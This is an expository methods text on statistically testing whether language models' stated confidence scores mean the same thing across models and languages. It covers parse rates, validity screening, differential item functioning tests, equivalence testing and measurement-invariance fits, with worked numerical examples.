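A program usually extracts the confidence score from a model's reply, and it sometimes fails. Karmakar and Chatterjee call the share of replies with a usable number the parse rate. They excluded any combination of model, benchmark and prompt with a parse rate below 0.80, because the replies that do parse may no longer represent the rest.

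Parsing failures can be concentrated in one prompt. Mistral-7B's parse rate on a set of film reviews was 0.002 with one wording of the task and 0.988 with another. An average over prompts would have hidden the failure. Asking for confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal also raised this model's parse rate on the science questions from 0.21 to 0.78.

The audit's largest confidence gaps were on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question. The table gives the average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for only the prompts that met the minimum parse rate.

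| Model | Accuracy | Gap when asked for a decimal | Gap when asked for a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 78 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 71 | 70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 67 | 65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 | 70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 60 | 32 |

Moving the minimum from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.90 changed the gaps in the decimal column by no more than two points. Llama's much smaller percentage gap comes from a single prompt, because the others fell below 0.80.

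Requiring a minimum parse rate limits the bias from unparsed replies but doesn't remove it. If 80% of replies parse and their average confidence is 0.90, the average for all replies could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. So it helps to check whether the unparsed replies differ in accuracy from the rest. In Cacioli's trivia study, parsing failed for 18.8% of correct answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, dropping the failures would lower a model's measured accuracy from, say, 70% to 68% and make the model look slightly more overconfident than it is.

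Parsers can also record scores that the model never gave. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found that 980 of the 1,500 confidence scores recorded for GPT-oss-120B were a default of 50 that the program had inserted when it found no number. In *Not One Belief* (2026), an older file contained confidences that a program had divided by 100 twice, which changed one ECE from 0.50 to 0.58. Researchers can find such mistakes only if they keep the raw replies. They should also record refusals separately, since a model that declines to answer has not expressed confidence in an answer.

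### Screening for uninformative patterns

Some scores parse correctly but carry no information about which answers are right. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with people who answer "true" to every question, so personality tests include validity scales to detect this. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli adapted these scales to test 20 models on 524 items. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli calculated six indices from these choices.

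| Index | Definition |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers the model bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers it withdraws |
| RBS | Share of correct answers it withdraws minus the share of wrong answers it withdraws |
| TRIN | Share of its choices that match its more common choice, keep or withdraw |

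Cacioli judged a model invalid if L was at least 0.95, if F or Fp was at least 0.50, or if RBS was above zero. Four models met at least one condition: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B. The main result was a very large difference, 2.17 standard deviations, in the correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct, which averaged −0.20 in these four models and 0.18 in the other 16. Cacioli described this correlation as algebraically independent of the screening indices.

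It isn't. Let a and b be the numbers of correct and wrong answers the model keeps, and c and d the numbers of correct and wrong answers it withdraws. Then

RBS = c/(a + c) − d/(b + d) = (bc − ad) / [(a + c)(b + d)],

and the correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct is

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The numerators differ only in sign, and both denominators are positive, so the RBS is positive exactly when the correlation is negative. For example, if a model keeps 60 of 80 correct answers and 18 of 20 wrong ones, its RBS is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and its correlation is −0.14.

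Every model with a negative correlation was thus classified as invalid under the rule, and correlations were then lower in the invalid group. Three of the four invalid models had a positive RBS. The fourth, Qwen 80B Thinking, had an L of 0.97. It withdrew almost none of its wrong answers, so its correlation could hardly have been strongly positive. The algebra determines only the direction of the difference, and most of the invalid group's negative average came from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was −0.80.

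That figure came from a recording error. In November 2026, Cacioli published a corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* that replaces the earlier paper and acknowledges the equivalence. The software had recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as answers that the model kept and bet on, and then scored them as wrong. Cacioli removed the free-text questions where this had happened, because their grading was also unreliable, leaving 452 items. The new analysis classifies one model as invalid, four as uncertain and 15 as valid. DeepSeek-R1 is still invalid, but only because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Under the new rules, a model must have a detectable positive correlation to count as valid, so comparing correlations between the groups can no longer test anything.

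That leaves a quick check of whether a model keeps nearly all its answers, withdraws nearly all of them, or withdraws wrong answers less often than right ones. To establish that a model keeps at least 90% of its wrong answers, Cacioli requires 35 errors if the model keeps all of them and 139 if it keeps 95%. A model with 94% accuracy would need nearly 600 questions to make 35 errors. In random halves of the 452 items, only six of the 20 verdicts came out the same at least 90% of the time.

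For numerical confidence, whether a model counts as valid also depends on the cutoff between high and low confidence. Cacioli applied the corrected check to 33 models that had stated their confidence on up to 1,500 questions each. With a cutoff of 50, 24 models were invalid because almost all their scores lay above it. With a cutoff of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 were valid. In the earlier trivia study, all seven small models were invalid at a cutoff of 50, which is little evidence of whether they would be valid at a higher one. Researchers should choose the cutoff in advance, ideally the one that users will apply.

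Scores that fail the check can still be useful for some purposes. Model A from the opening example marks every answer "90%" and could not pass, but it can stay in a comparison of accuracy at that score. It has to be left out of any analysis of slopes or correlations because its scores don't vary.

### When models use only a few scores

Many models that pass still use only a few values on the scale. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B gave eight distinct confidence values on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found a median of six usable levels across 25 combinations of models and benchmarks. Asking for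 three decimals made the ranking of cases worse in all six combinations tested.

With so few distinct confidence scores, a small change in the cutoff can greatly change how many answers are rejected. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's answers gave 97.9% accuracy, but reaching 98% required moving the cutoff to the next score and rejecting 39.7%.

Tied scores can also reverse the ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measured the area under the curve. By convention, accuracy counts as 1 when the user rejects everything. If a model has an accuracy of 0.7 and gives every answer the same score, a straight line between the curve's only two points gives an area of 0.85. A stepwise curve stays at 0.7 until the end and gives an area of 0.70. The stepwise result is fairer because a score that is the same for every answer cannot identify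 any errors.

One study compared five methods with Qwen3-32B on four benchmarks, measuring the area under a curve drawn with either straight lines or steps between points. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. The average of several stated confidences ranked fourth with straight lines and first with steps, although its area barely changed. Token probabilities had almost no ties and scored 0.723 either way.

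Steps are the right choice if users accept or reject all tied answers together. A user could reach points between two steps by rejecting some tied answers at random. But this would not improve accuracy within the group with the highest score, where the straight line to 1 overstates performance the most.

Sparse scores also affect the choice of invariance test. If a model uses eight values, its scores are in effect eight categories, some of which may be empty in another context. Researchers can merge rare categories, but they must do so the same way in every context, or the merging itself will create a difference between contexts.

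## Testing whether equal confidence means equal accuracy

Predictive invariance involves only the confidence score, whether the answer was right, and the context, all of which a researcher can observe. That makes it easier to test than measurement invariance, and researchers can test it with only small changes to methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF).

Take two models, again called A and B, that now use three confidence scores. Each model gives 100 answers at each score.

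| Stated confidence | A's right answers | B's right answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 80% | 82 | 68 | 14 |
| 95% | 94 | 85 | 9 |

A is close to calibrated and B is overconfident at every score. A test has to show whether gaps like these are larger than chance would produce and whether they vary with the score. Whether they matter to a user is a separate judgement.

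### Matching answers by stated confidence

An ordinary DIF analysis compares how people from different groups but with the same total score do on one exam question. The response is whether a person got the question right, and the total score is the matching variable. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this method to language models. It sorts them into three ability bands and compares how often two groups of models in the same band pass a given item on a safety benchmark.

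For calibration, the response is whether an answer is correct, the matching variable is its stated confidence, and the group is the context. The researcher usually runs one test on all the questions instead of a separate test for each.

The matching variable also plays a different role in DIF testing, where a total score is a noisy stand-in for latent ability. Because of that noise, a fair question may appear to have DIF when two groups differ in average ability. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) examines when matching on an observed score amounts to matching on ability. *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression DIF procedures* (DeMars, 2009) adapts a correction for the noise, which reduced false alarms in tests for uniform DIF but not in the logistic test for non-uniform DIF.

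A test of predictive invariance should leave that correction out. A developer who accepts answers marked "90%" never sees the certainty behind them, so the test should match answers on the stated score. Without the correction, though, a positive result doesn't show that the models express certainty differently, because unequal accuracy alone can produce one.

### Logistic regression

Swaminathan and Rogers (1990) proposed logistic regression as a way to detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct and x its stated confidence. Let L = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logit or log odds of x, and let G be 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The researcher fits three equations, each with one more term than the last:

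M0: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L

M1: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂G

M2: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂G + β₃LG

In M0, β₀ is the log odds of being right when stated confidence is 50%, because L is then zero. The slope β₁ is how much the log odds of being right rise when L rises by one. A perfectly calibrated model has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, while a slope between 0 and 1 means a model's scores are too extreme. The statistician David Cox proposed this line in 1958, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls it the most prominent method for correcting medical risk scores. Predictive invariance requires only that β₀ and β₁ be the same in both contexts.

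In M1, β₂ is a constant difference in log odds across all levels of stated confidence, which is uniform DIF. In M2, β₃ lets the difference grow or shrink as stated confidence rises, which is non-uniform DIF.

A likelihood-ratio test shows whether an extra term improves the fit by more than chance would. The statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the equations with and without the term. For one extra term, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

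Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, recommends testing the interaction first, by comparing M1 with M2, and testing context alone only if the interaction isn't significant. For models A and B, the interaction test gives a statistic of 0.48 (p = 0.49), so there is no sign that the difference in log odds changes along the confidence scale. The test of context alone gives 14.1 (p ≈ 0.0002). The estimates in M1 are β₁ = 0.79 and β₂ = −0.75, so at the same stated confidence, B's odds of being right are e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47 times A's.

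With the interaction included, β₂ is the difference only at 50% confidence, a score neither model gave in the example. In M2, the estimated difference is −0.48 at 50% confidence and −0.91 at 90%. A researcher interested in a 90% cutoff can subtract 2.20, the logit of 0.9, from L before fitting, so that β₂ is the difference at that cutoff.

Swaminathan and Rogers tested β₂ and β₃ together with a Wald test, which needs only the estimates from M2 and their standard errors. In Paek's simulations, likelihood-ratio tests detected DIF slightly more often than Wald tests did, especially in small samples. Testing one coefficient at a time also raised the detection rate, typically by a few percentage points.

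All three equations assume that the log odds of being right rise in a straight line with L. If the true relation is curved and the two models use different parts of the scale, the regression can show a difference that does not exist. Most language models use only a handful of scores, so the researcher can often replace the straight line with a separate intercept for each score.

### Scores of 0% and 100%

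The logits of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the regression can't use those scores as they are. Dropping them would be a poor solution, because users are most likely to accept answers marked "100%".

Verbal labels that cover a range avoid the infinite logits that come from confidence scores of 0 and 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives each of its ten labels the midpoint of that label's range, from 0.05 to 0.95, so the logits stay between about -2.94 and 2.94.

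A common fix for percentages is to move the extreme scores slightly inwards, but the result depends on how far they are moved. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it marks "70%" and on 90% of those it marks "100%". Replacing 100% with 99% gives a slope of 0.36, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 0.22. The researcher should choose the replacement in advance, use it in every context, and check whether another value changes the conclusion. Using a separate intercept for "100%" avoids the need to choose a replacement.

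### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test doesn't require converting stated confidence to logits or assuming a linear relationship. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced it in biostatistics in 1959, and *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) credits Holland and Thayer (1988) with its use for DIF.

The researcher makes one small table for each stated score k. Let a and b be A's right and wrong answers at that score, c and d B's right and wrong answers, and T the total. The common odds ratio is

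α = Σ(a_k d_k / T_k) / Σ(b_k c_k / T_k).

| Stated confidence | a | b | c | d | ad/T | bc/T | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 15.75 | 8.25 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 82 | 18 | 68 | 32 | 13.12 | 6.12 | 2.14 |
| 95% | 94 | 6 | 85 | 15 | 7.05 | 2.55 | 2.76 |
| All | | | | | 35.92 | 16.92 | 2.12 |

A's odds of being right are thus about 2.12 times B's at the same stated confidence. The logistic regression gave nearly the same figure, 1/0.47, or about 2.13.

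To test whether the ratio differs from 1, suppose the two models were equally accurate at each score. Together they got 125 answers right at 70%, so A's expected share is half of that, or 62.5. The corresponding figures at 80% and 95% are 75 and 89.5, for a total of 227. A actually got 246 right. With n_A and n_B answers from the two models at a score, r of them right and w wrong in total, the variance of A's number right is

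Var(a) = n_A n_B r w / (T²(T − 1)).

The three variances are 11.78, 9.42 and 4.72, which add up to 25.92. The test statistic, with the usual correction of 0.5 for whole-number counts, is

χ² = (|246 − 227| − 0.5)² / 25.92 = 13.2,

and p is about 0.0003.

When models use only a few scores, the test may have nothing to compare. If A gives only 85% and 95% while B gives only 80% and 90%, every table has an empty row. Logistic regression would still give an answer, but only by using its straight-line assumption to estimate each model's accuracy at scores it never gave.

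Merging nearby scores can fill the tables, but it can also create a false difference in accuracy between contexts. For example, answers marked "70%" might be right 70% of the time and answers marked "90%" right 90% of the time in each of two contexts. In one context, 80 of every 100 answers get the higher score, while in the other only 20 do. After the two scores are merged, accuracy is 86% in the first context and 74% in the second, even though predictive invariance holds exactly for the original scores.

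### The ETS classes

Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35. For the example, this gives −2.35 × 0.753 = −1.77. The negative sign means that accuracy at a given score is lower for B, the group under study, than for A, the reference group.

The standard error takes a longer formula. Write P = (a + d)/T, Q = (b + c)/T, R = ad/T and S = bc/T for each score, and R₊ and S₊ for the sums of R and S over the scores. Then

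Var(ln α) = ΣPR/(2R₊²) + Σ(PS + QR)/(2R₊S₊) + ΣQS/(2S₊²).

In the example, this is 0.0079 + 0.0207 + 0.0127 = 0.0413. Its square root is 0.203, and multiplying that by 2.35 gives a standard error of 0.48 on the delta scale.

ETS sorts exam questions into three classes by these two numbers.

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Delta is below 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Neither A nor C |
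| C | Delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 in size, in a one-sided 5% test |

The example's delta is above 1.5 in size, but it exceeds 1 by only 0.77/0.48 = 1.61 standard errors. Class C requires 1.645, so the example falls into class B. If the accuracies stayed the same, 105 answers per score instead of 100 would be enough to reach class C, and 200 would reach it easily by lowering the standard error to 0.34. With only 25 answers per score, the standard error would be 0.96, delta would no longer differ significantly from 0, and the comparison would fall into class A.

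A class therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, and class A may only mean that the sample was small. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even with large samples. This is partly because, if the true delta is exactly 1.5 in size, the estimate will be smaller than that about half the time, however many people take the test.

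In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied these classes to 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They matched models on ability and compared three model families with the Llama family. Between 30% and 45% of the questions fell into class B or C, depending on the family. The study measured ordinary DIF in right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often confidence scores would fail a test of predictive invariance.

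### Gaps in percentage points

Odds ratios make it hard to judge whether a difference matters, because the same ratio can correspond to different gaps in accuracy. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* points out that one delta unit separates an accuracy of 50% from one of about 39%. Near the top of the scale, where users set most cutoffs, the same unit separates 90% from 85%.

ETS used Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and a second method, standardisation, to describe it (Dorans and Holland, 1992, *DIF Detection and Description*). Standardisation averages the gaps in accuracy at each score, usually weighting each gap by how often the group under study has that score. In the example, B uses all three scores equally often, so the gaps of 15, 14 and 9 points average 12.7. If B gave 80% of its answers a score of "95%" and 10% each of the other two scores, the average would be 10.1.

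Paek reports that Dorans and Holland treated gaps of 5 percentage points as worth inspecting and gaps of 10 points as unusual enough to need careful examination. The difference in the example is large by that standard, although its ETS class is only B. The percentage-point gap seems the better guide for confidence scores because it translates directly into errors. A developer with a cutoff of 90% would accept only the answers marked "95%", and 15% of those from B would be wrong, compared with 6% of those from A.

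For each of 25 models, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) picked the lowest confidence cutoff that gave 95% accuracy on English questions, then applied the same cutoff to other languages. Accepted answers were 92.6% accurate across those languages and 90.0% accurate in Tamil, where the error rate was twice the English rate. The models also accepted a smaller share of answers in Tamil, 80% against an average of 85% in English, so the higher error rate did not come from accepting more. These were decision models like Imam's, so their confidence probably came from option probabilities rather than stated scores.

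The same conversion works for effect sizes from ordinary DIF. Dhar and colleagues found that translation shifted question difficulty by an average of 1.14 logits on a maths benchmark and 1.50 on MMLU. Pooled over both benchmarks, the shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

### Curves that cross

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the results at each score into one ratio, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose models C and D each give 100 answers at the same three scores.

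| Stated confidence | C's right answers | D's right answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 64 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 90 | 76 | 2.84 |

The sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula are both 30.3, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The average gap in percentage points is exactly 0. Yet a developer who accepts only answers marked "95%" would get wrong answers 10% of the time from C and 24% of the time from D. The interaction term in the logistic regression detects the difference, with a p-value of about 0.001.

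Simulations support using logistic regression here. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found that logistic regression was more powerful than Mantel-Haenszel for non-uniform DIF and just as powerful for uniform DIF. However, its test statistic did not follow the expected distribution for very difficult questions that sharply separated strong from weak test takers. A similar problem might arise at confidence scores where wrong answers are scarce.

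A researcher who prefers Mantel-Haenszel can add a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls along the scale. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) combined such a test with Mantel-Haenszel in a single decision rule. In simulations, the rule had good power and kept false alarms under control in a variety of conditions.

Some contexts have too many distinct scores for separate tables, for example when each score is the average of several stated confidences. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) describes a plot that needs no bins. The plot sorts one group's answers by score and keeps a running total of how far each outcome is above or below the average for all answers at that score. The slope over any stretch is the average difference there, so a flat line means no difference. For model C, the total would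 fall by 7 answers at 70%, stay level at 80% and climb back to 0 at 95%, showing that the model is less accurate than average at 70% and more accurate at 95%. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) turns summary measures of such deviations into p-values.

### Showing that two contexts are alike

A non-significant result doesn't show that accuracy is the same. In Paek's simulations, the test for uniform DIF detected an average gap of 10 percentage points only 39% of the time with 100 people in each group, 65% with 200, 80% with 300 and 95% with 500. Paek still recommends concluding that there is no DIF if neither test is significant. With 100 people per group, someone who followed this procedure would wrongly conclude that most questions with a 10-point gap have no DIF.

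Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful gap in accuracy unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses the largest gap that would be harmless, say 5 percentage points, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, the test supports treating the gap as harmless. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.

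For models A and B, the average gap of 12.7 points has a standard error of 3.3, so the interval runs from about 7 to 18 points, which is clear evidence against equivalence. But with samples this size, two equivalent models would also have trouble passing an equivalence test, because the interval would extend about 5 points to each side even if their observed accuracies matched exactly.

At a single score, if both contexts have an accuracy of p and the harmless gap is m, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about

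n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

independent answers per context. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.05, n is 617. With p = 0.8, it is nearly 1,100.

A statistically significant difference in accuracy can still be too small to matter. If the gap is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, the 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8. The accuracies differ, but a user who can tolerate a 5-point gap may treat the scores as interchangeable.

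Equivalence also has to hold at each score the user relies on. Models C and D have an average gap of zero, so with enough data they would pass a test based on the average. Requiring every score to pass separately would prevent this. That requires more data, but no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim of equivalence.

Two studies of language show why the size of the interval matters. Imam found that overconfidence varied across 26 languages with a standard deviation of 0.015, when chance alone would produce about 0.014. This rules out large differences between most of those languages, but not the shift in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, where overconfidence averaged 1.6 points higher outside English. If only English differed by that much among Imam's languages, the standard deviation would barely change. The studies also covered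 different languages. Imam's model was built for European ones, while the languages with larger losses of accuracy in the other study included Swahili and Tamil. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that a cutoff chosen in English is safe in other languages.

### Answers that are not independent

The standard errors described so far treat answers as independent, so they are usually too small when questions come in clusters. Paquin and Jain tested whether features of a question's wording predict its difficulty in the same way in science subjects and in others. When they treated all 14,042 questions as independent, their overall test statistic was 138. Allowing for clustering within the 57 subjects raised the standard errors by a median factor of 1.65 and cut the statistic to 28. A bootstrap designed for small numbers of clusters then gave p = 0.060, so the result was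 no longer significant.

Calibration data may need a different factor, but applying the same one would raise the standard error for models A and B from 0.48 to 0.79. The difference would still be significant, at 2.2 standard errors from 0, but doubling the number of answers would no longer be enough to reach class C.

Likelihood-ratio tests and the Mantel-Haenszel statistic both assume independent answers, so a researcher with clustered data could instead use a Wald test with cluster-robust standard errors, despite the slight loss of power Paek found. Another option is to draw whole clusters at random with replacement, refit the regression each time, and see how much the coefficients vary. If both models answered the same questions, each draw should keep both models' answers to each question together.

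Repeated ratings of one answer need the same care. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), ten models judged in six languages whether responses were true. The language of the judgement doesn't change whether a response is correct, so repeating the judgement in other languages adds no information about the accuracy of the responses. The paper therefore counts each response once when analysing accuracy. It also acknowledges that several of its other tests don't account for questions shared between conditions.

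### Testing many contexts at once

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally accurate at every score, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.0011. The difference between A and B, with p ≈ 0.0003, would still be significant. Holm's method controls false alarms equally well and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit.

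The correction requires valid p-values. Paquin and Jain examined nine wording features. Five remained significant under Holm's method when they treated the questions as independent, but only one did when they used the cluster bootstrap.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* sets its cutoff by simulating data without DIF. It records the largest statistic for any item in each run and uses the value that only 5% of runs exceed. This cutoff accounts for the number of tests and for any correlation between them that the simulation reproduces.

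*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares calibration intercepts and slopes between groups of hospital patients, much as a comparison of language models would. It uses a Bonferroni correction but only 100 bootstrap draws, too few to estimate the very small p-values that the correction requires. It also interprets an intercept above 0 as overestimated risk. When the slope is 1, a positive intercept in this kind of regression means underestimated risk, because outcomes are more frequent than the scores predict. For a language model, it would mean underconfidence.

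The share of questions flagged helps show whether chance could explain the flags as a group. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a Mantel-Haenszel analysis flags only about 5% of questions for DIF, many of the flags could be false alarms. Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF in an average of 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the MMLU questions they tested, far more than chance alone would produce.

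Testing all the contexts together first is often better than starting with separate pairs. For ten models, the researcher gives nine of them their own β₂ and β₃, then tests the nine interactions together and, after that, the nine differences in level together. The researcher needs to compare separate pairs only if one of these tests is significant, and can limit those comparisons to scores above the cutoff if planning to apply a single one.

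## Testing whether equal certainty produces equal confidence scores

Suppose two models, E and F, have the same latent certainty about every answer, and this certainty is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher asks both models whether they are confident in each answer. E outputs "yes" when its certainty is above −1, and F does so when its certainty is above 0. E therefore outputs "yes" for 84% of its answers and F for 50%, although they are equally certain about each one.

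The difference matters to a user. Suppose an answer with certainty w has a probability Φ(w) of being right, where Φ(w) is the share of a standard normal distribution below w. Both models then get half their answers right, but E is right on 58% of the answers it says yes to and F on 75%. A test of predictive invariance would detect that gap, but finding its cause requires a model of how certainty turns into a score.

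### A threshold model for one score

For a score with ordered categories, such as a set of verbal labels, the usual model is

P(X ≥ k | w, v) = Φ(λ_v w − τ_kv).

The left side is the probability that an answer with latent certainty w gets a score in category k or higher in context v. The slope λ_v measures how strongly the score depends on certainty, and τ_kv is the threshold for category k. An answer with w = τ_kv/λ_v scores in category k or higher half the time. A scale with ten labels has nine thresholds, and measurement invariance requires the slope and all nine thresholds to be the same in every context. E and F are an extreme case with no noise, so their curves jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

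A single yes-or-no question can't test this, because a high yes-rate can come from a low threshold or from high certainty. A model with F's threshold of 0 but an average certainty of 1 would also say yes to 84% of its answers. More categories help only a little. If all the thresholds move by the same amount, the result looks like a change in average certainty, and if they all spread out, it looks like a change in how much certainty varies. A score with four categories has three thresholds, so after allowing for those two changes, only one difference is left to test. That test also assumes that latent certainty is normally distributed, because a skewed distribution can look like uneven thresholds.

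### A factor model for several scores

The way around this is to collect several confidence scores for each answer. A researcher might ask for a percentage, a verbal label, a bet and, in a separate prompt, the chance that the answer is wrong. If the scores have enough distinct values to count as continuous, the model for score j on answer i in context v is

X_ijv = ν_jv + λ_jv W_i + ε_ijv,

where ν is the intercept, λ the slope (also called the factor loading) and ε the noise. If certainty has mean α_v and variance ψ_v in context v, the average of score j is ν_jv + λ_jv α_v, and the covariance between scores j and k is λ_jv λ_kv ψ_v.

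Comparing products of covariances tests whether one latent variable is enough. With ψ = 1 and slopes of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the covariance of the first two scores is 0.56 and that of the last two is 0.30, which multiply to 0.168. The other two ways of splitting the four scores into pairs give 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which also equal 0.168. If the three products differ by more than chance allows, the scores don't all reflect a single variable with independent noise. In practice the test needs at least four scores, because three slopes can reproduce any ordinary set of three positive covariances.

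### The sequence of fits

The researcher fits the model to all contexts at once, three times, each time constraining more of its parameters to be equal across contexts. The table gives the degrees of freedom for four scores in two contexts. Degrees of freedom count how many features of the data the model could fail to match.

| Fit | Held equal across contexts | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
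| Configural | Only the structure: all four scores reflect one latent variable | 4 |
| Metric | Structure and slopes | 7 |
| Scalar | Structure, slopes and intercepts | 10 |

A latent variable has no natural units, so in the configural fit the researcher sets its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in every context. Once the researcher constrains the slopes to be equal across contexts, the variance can differ between them, and once the intercepts are also constrained to be equal, so can the mean. The noise can differ between contexts in every fit.

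If F's percentages are 10 points too high at every level of certainty and its other scores match E's, the metric fit will be good and the scalar fit poor. If F's percentages also rise only half as fast with certainty, the metric fit will be poor too.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticizes researchers for often failing to test the configural model properly before moving on. This test is especially important for language models because nobody has established that a percentage, a label and a bet measure the same thing in every model. If the configural model fits poorly, equal slopes and intercepts have no clear meaning.

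The standard fits also treat contexts as independent samples. Two models that answer the same questions will tend to be certain about the same ones, which breaks this assumption. The researcher can put both models' scores into one larger statistical model that allows the two certainties to correlate, as psychologists do when the same people fill in a questionnaire twice. A simpler option is to assign each question at random to one of the two models, but this halves the data.

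### How to judge the fit

Each fit gives a chi-square statistic, which is larger when the model's predicted averages and covariances are further from the observed ones. Adding constraints cannot make it smaller. The chi-square difference test compares the increase with what would be expected by chance. The metric fit in the table has 3 more degrees of freedom than the configural fit, so an increase above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level.

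With enough data, this test rejects invariance over trivial differences. Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with a baseline in which the scores don't correlate at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline).

(Negative differences count as zero.) A perfect fit has a CFI of 1. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) examined 20 fit indexes in simulated two-group comparisons. They recommended three, including the change in CFI, because these did not depend on sample size or model complexity. According to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), the usual rule is to accept the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

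For example, *Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* compares how South African first-year students in four language groups (Afrikaans, English, Sesotho and Setswana) answered a well-being questionnaire.

| Fit | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 716.43 | 296 | 0.940 | |
| Metric | 776.27 | 329 | 0.936 | −0.004 |
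| Scalar | 901.77 | 362 | 0.923 | −0.013 |
| Partial scalar | 879.69 | 361 | 0.926 | −0.010 |

By the 0.01 rule, the questionnaire has metric invariance but not scalar invariance. The chi-square test is stricter and rejects metric invariance as well. Chi-square rises by 59.8 on 33 degrees of freedom from the configural to the metric fit, which gives p ≈ 0.003 if these are ordinary chi-squares. A much smaller limit on the change in CFI would also reject metric invariance. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that lacked invariance and found that a change of 0.002 worked well as a general cutoff.

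The choice of rule seems to affect published conclusions. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed psychological studies and found that studies that reported indexes such as CFI also tended to report higher levels of invariance. That may be because the indexes are more lenient, or because researchers report whichever result looks better.

### Why the cutoffs may not carry over

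A CFI cutoff of 0.01 may not suit confidence scores, for several reasons. One is that CFI measures a model's misfit, its chi-square minus its degrees of freedom, relative to the baseline model's. In the South African data, the baseline's misfit is about 7,000, so CFI falls by 0.01 when the tested model's misfit grows by 70. If four confidence scores correlated weakly and the baseline's misfit were only 400, an increase of 4 would be enough. The chi-square would then have to rise by just 7 on 3 degrees of freedom, which happens by chance about 7% of the time when invariance holds. In a very large dataset with strongly correlated scores, the same cutoff could miss a serious difference.

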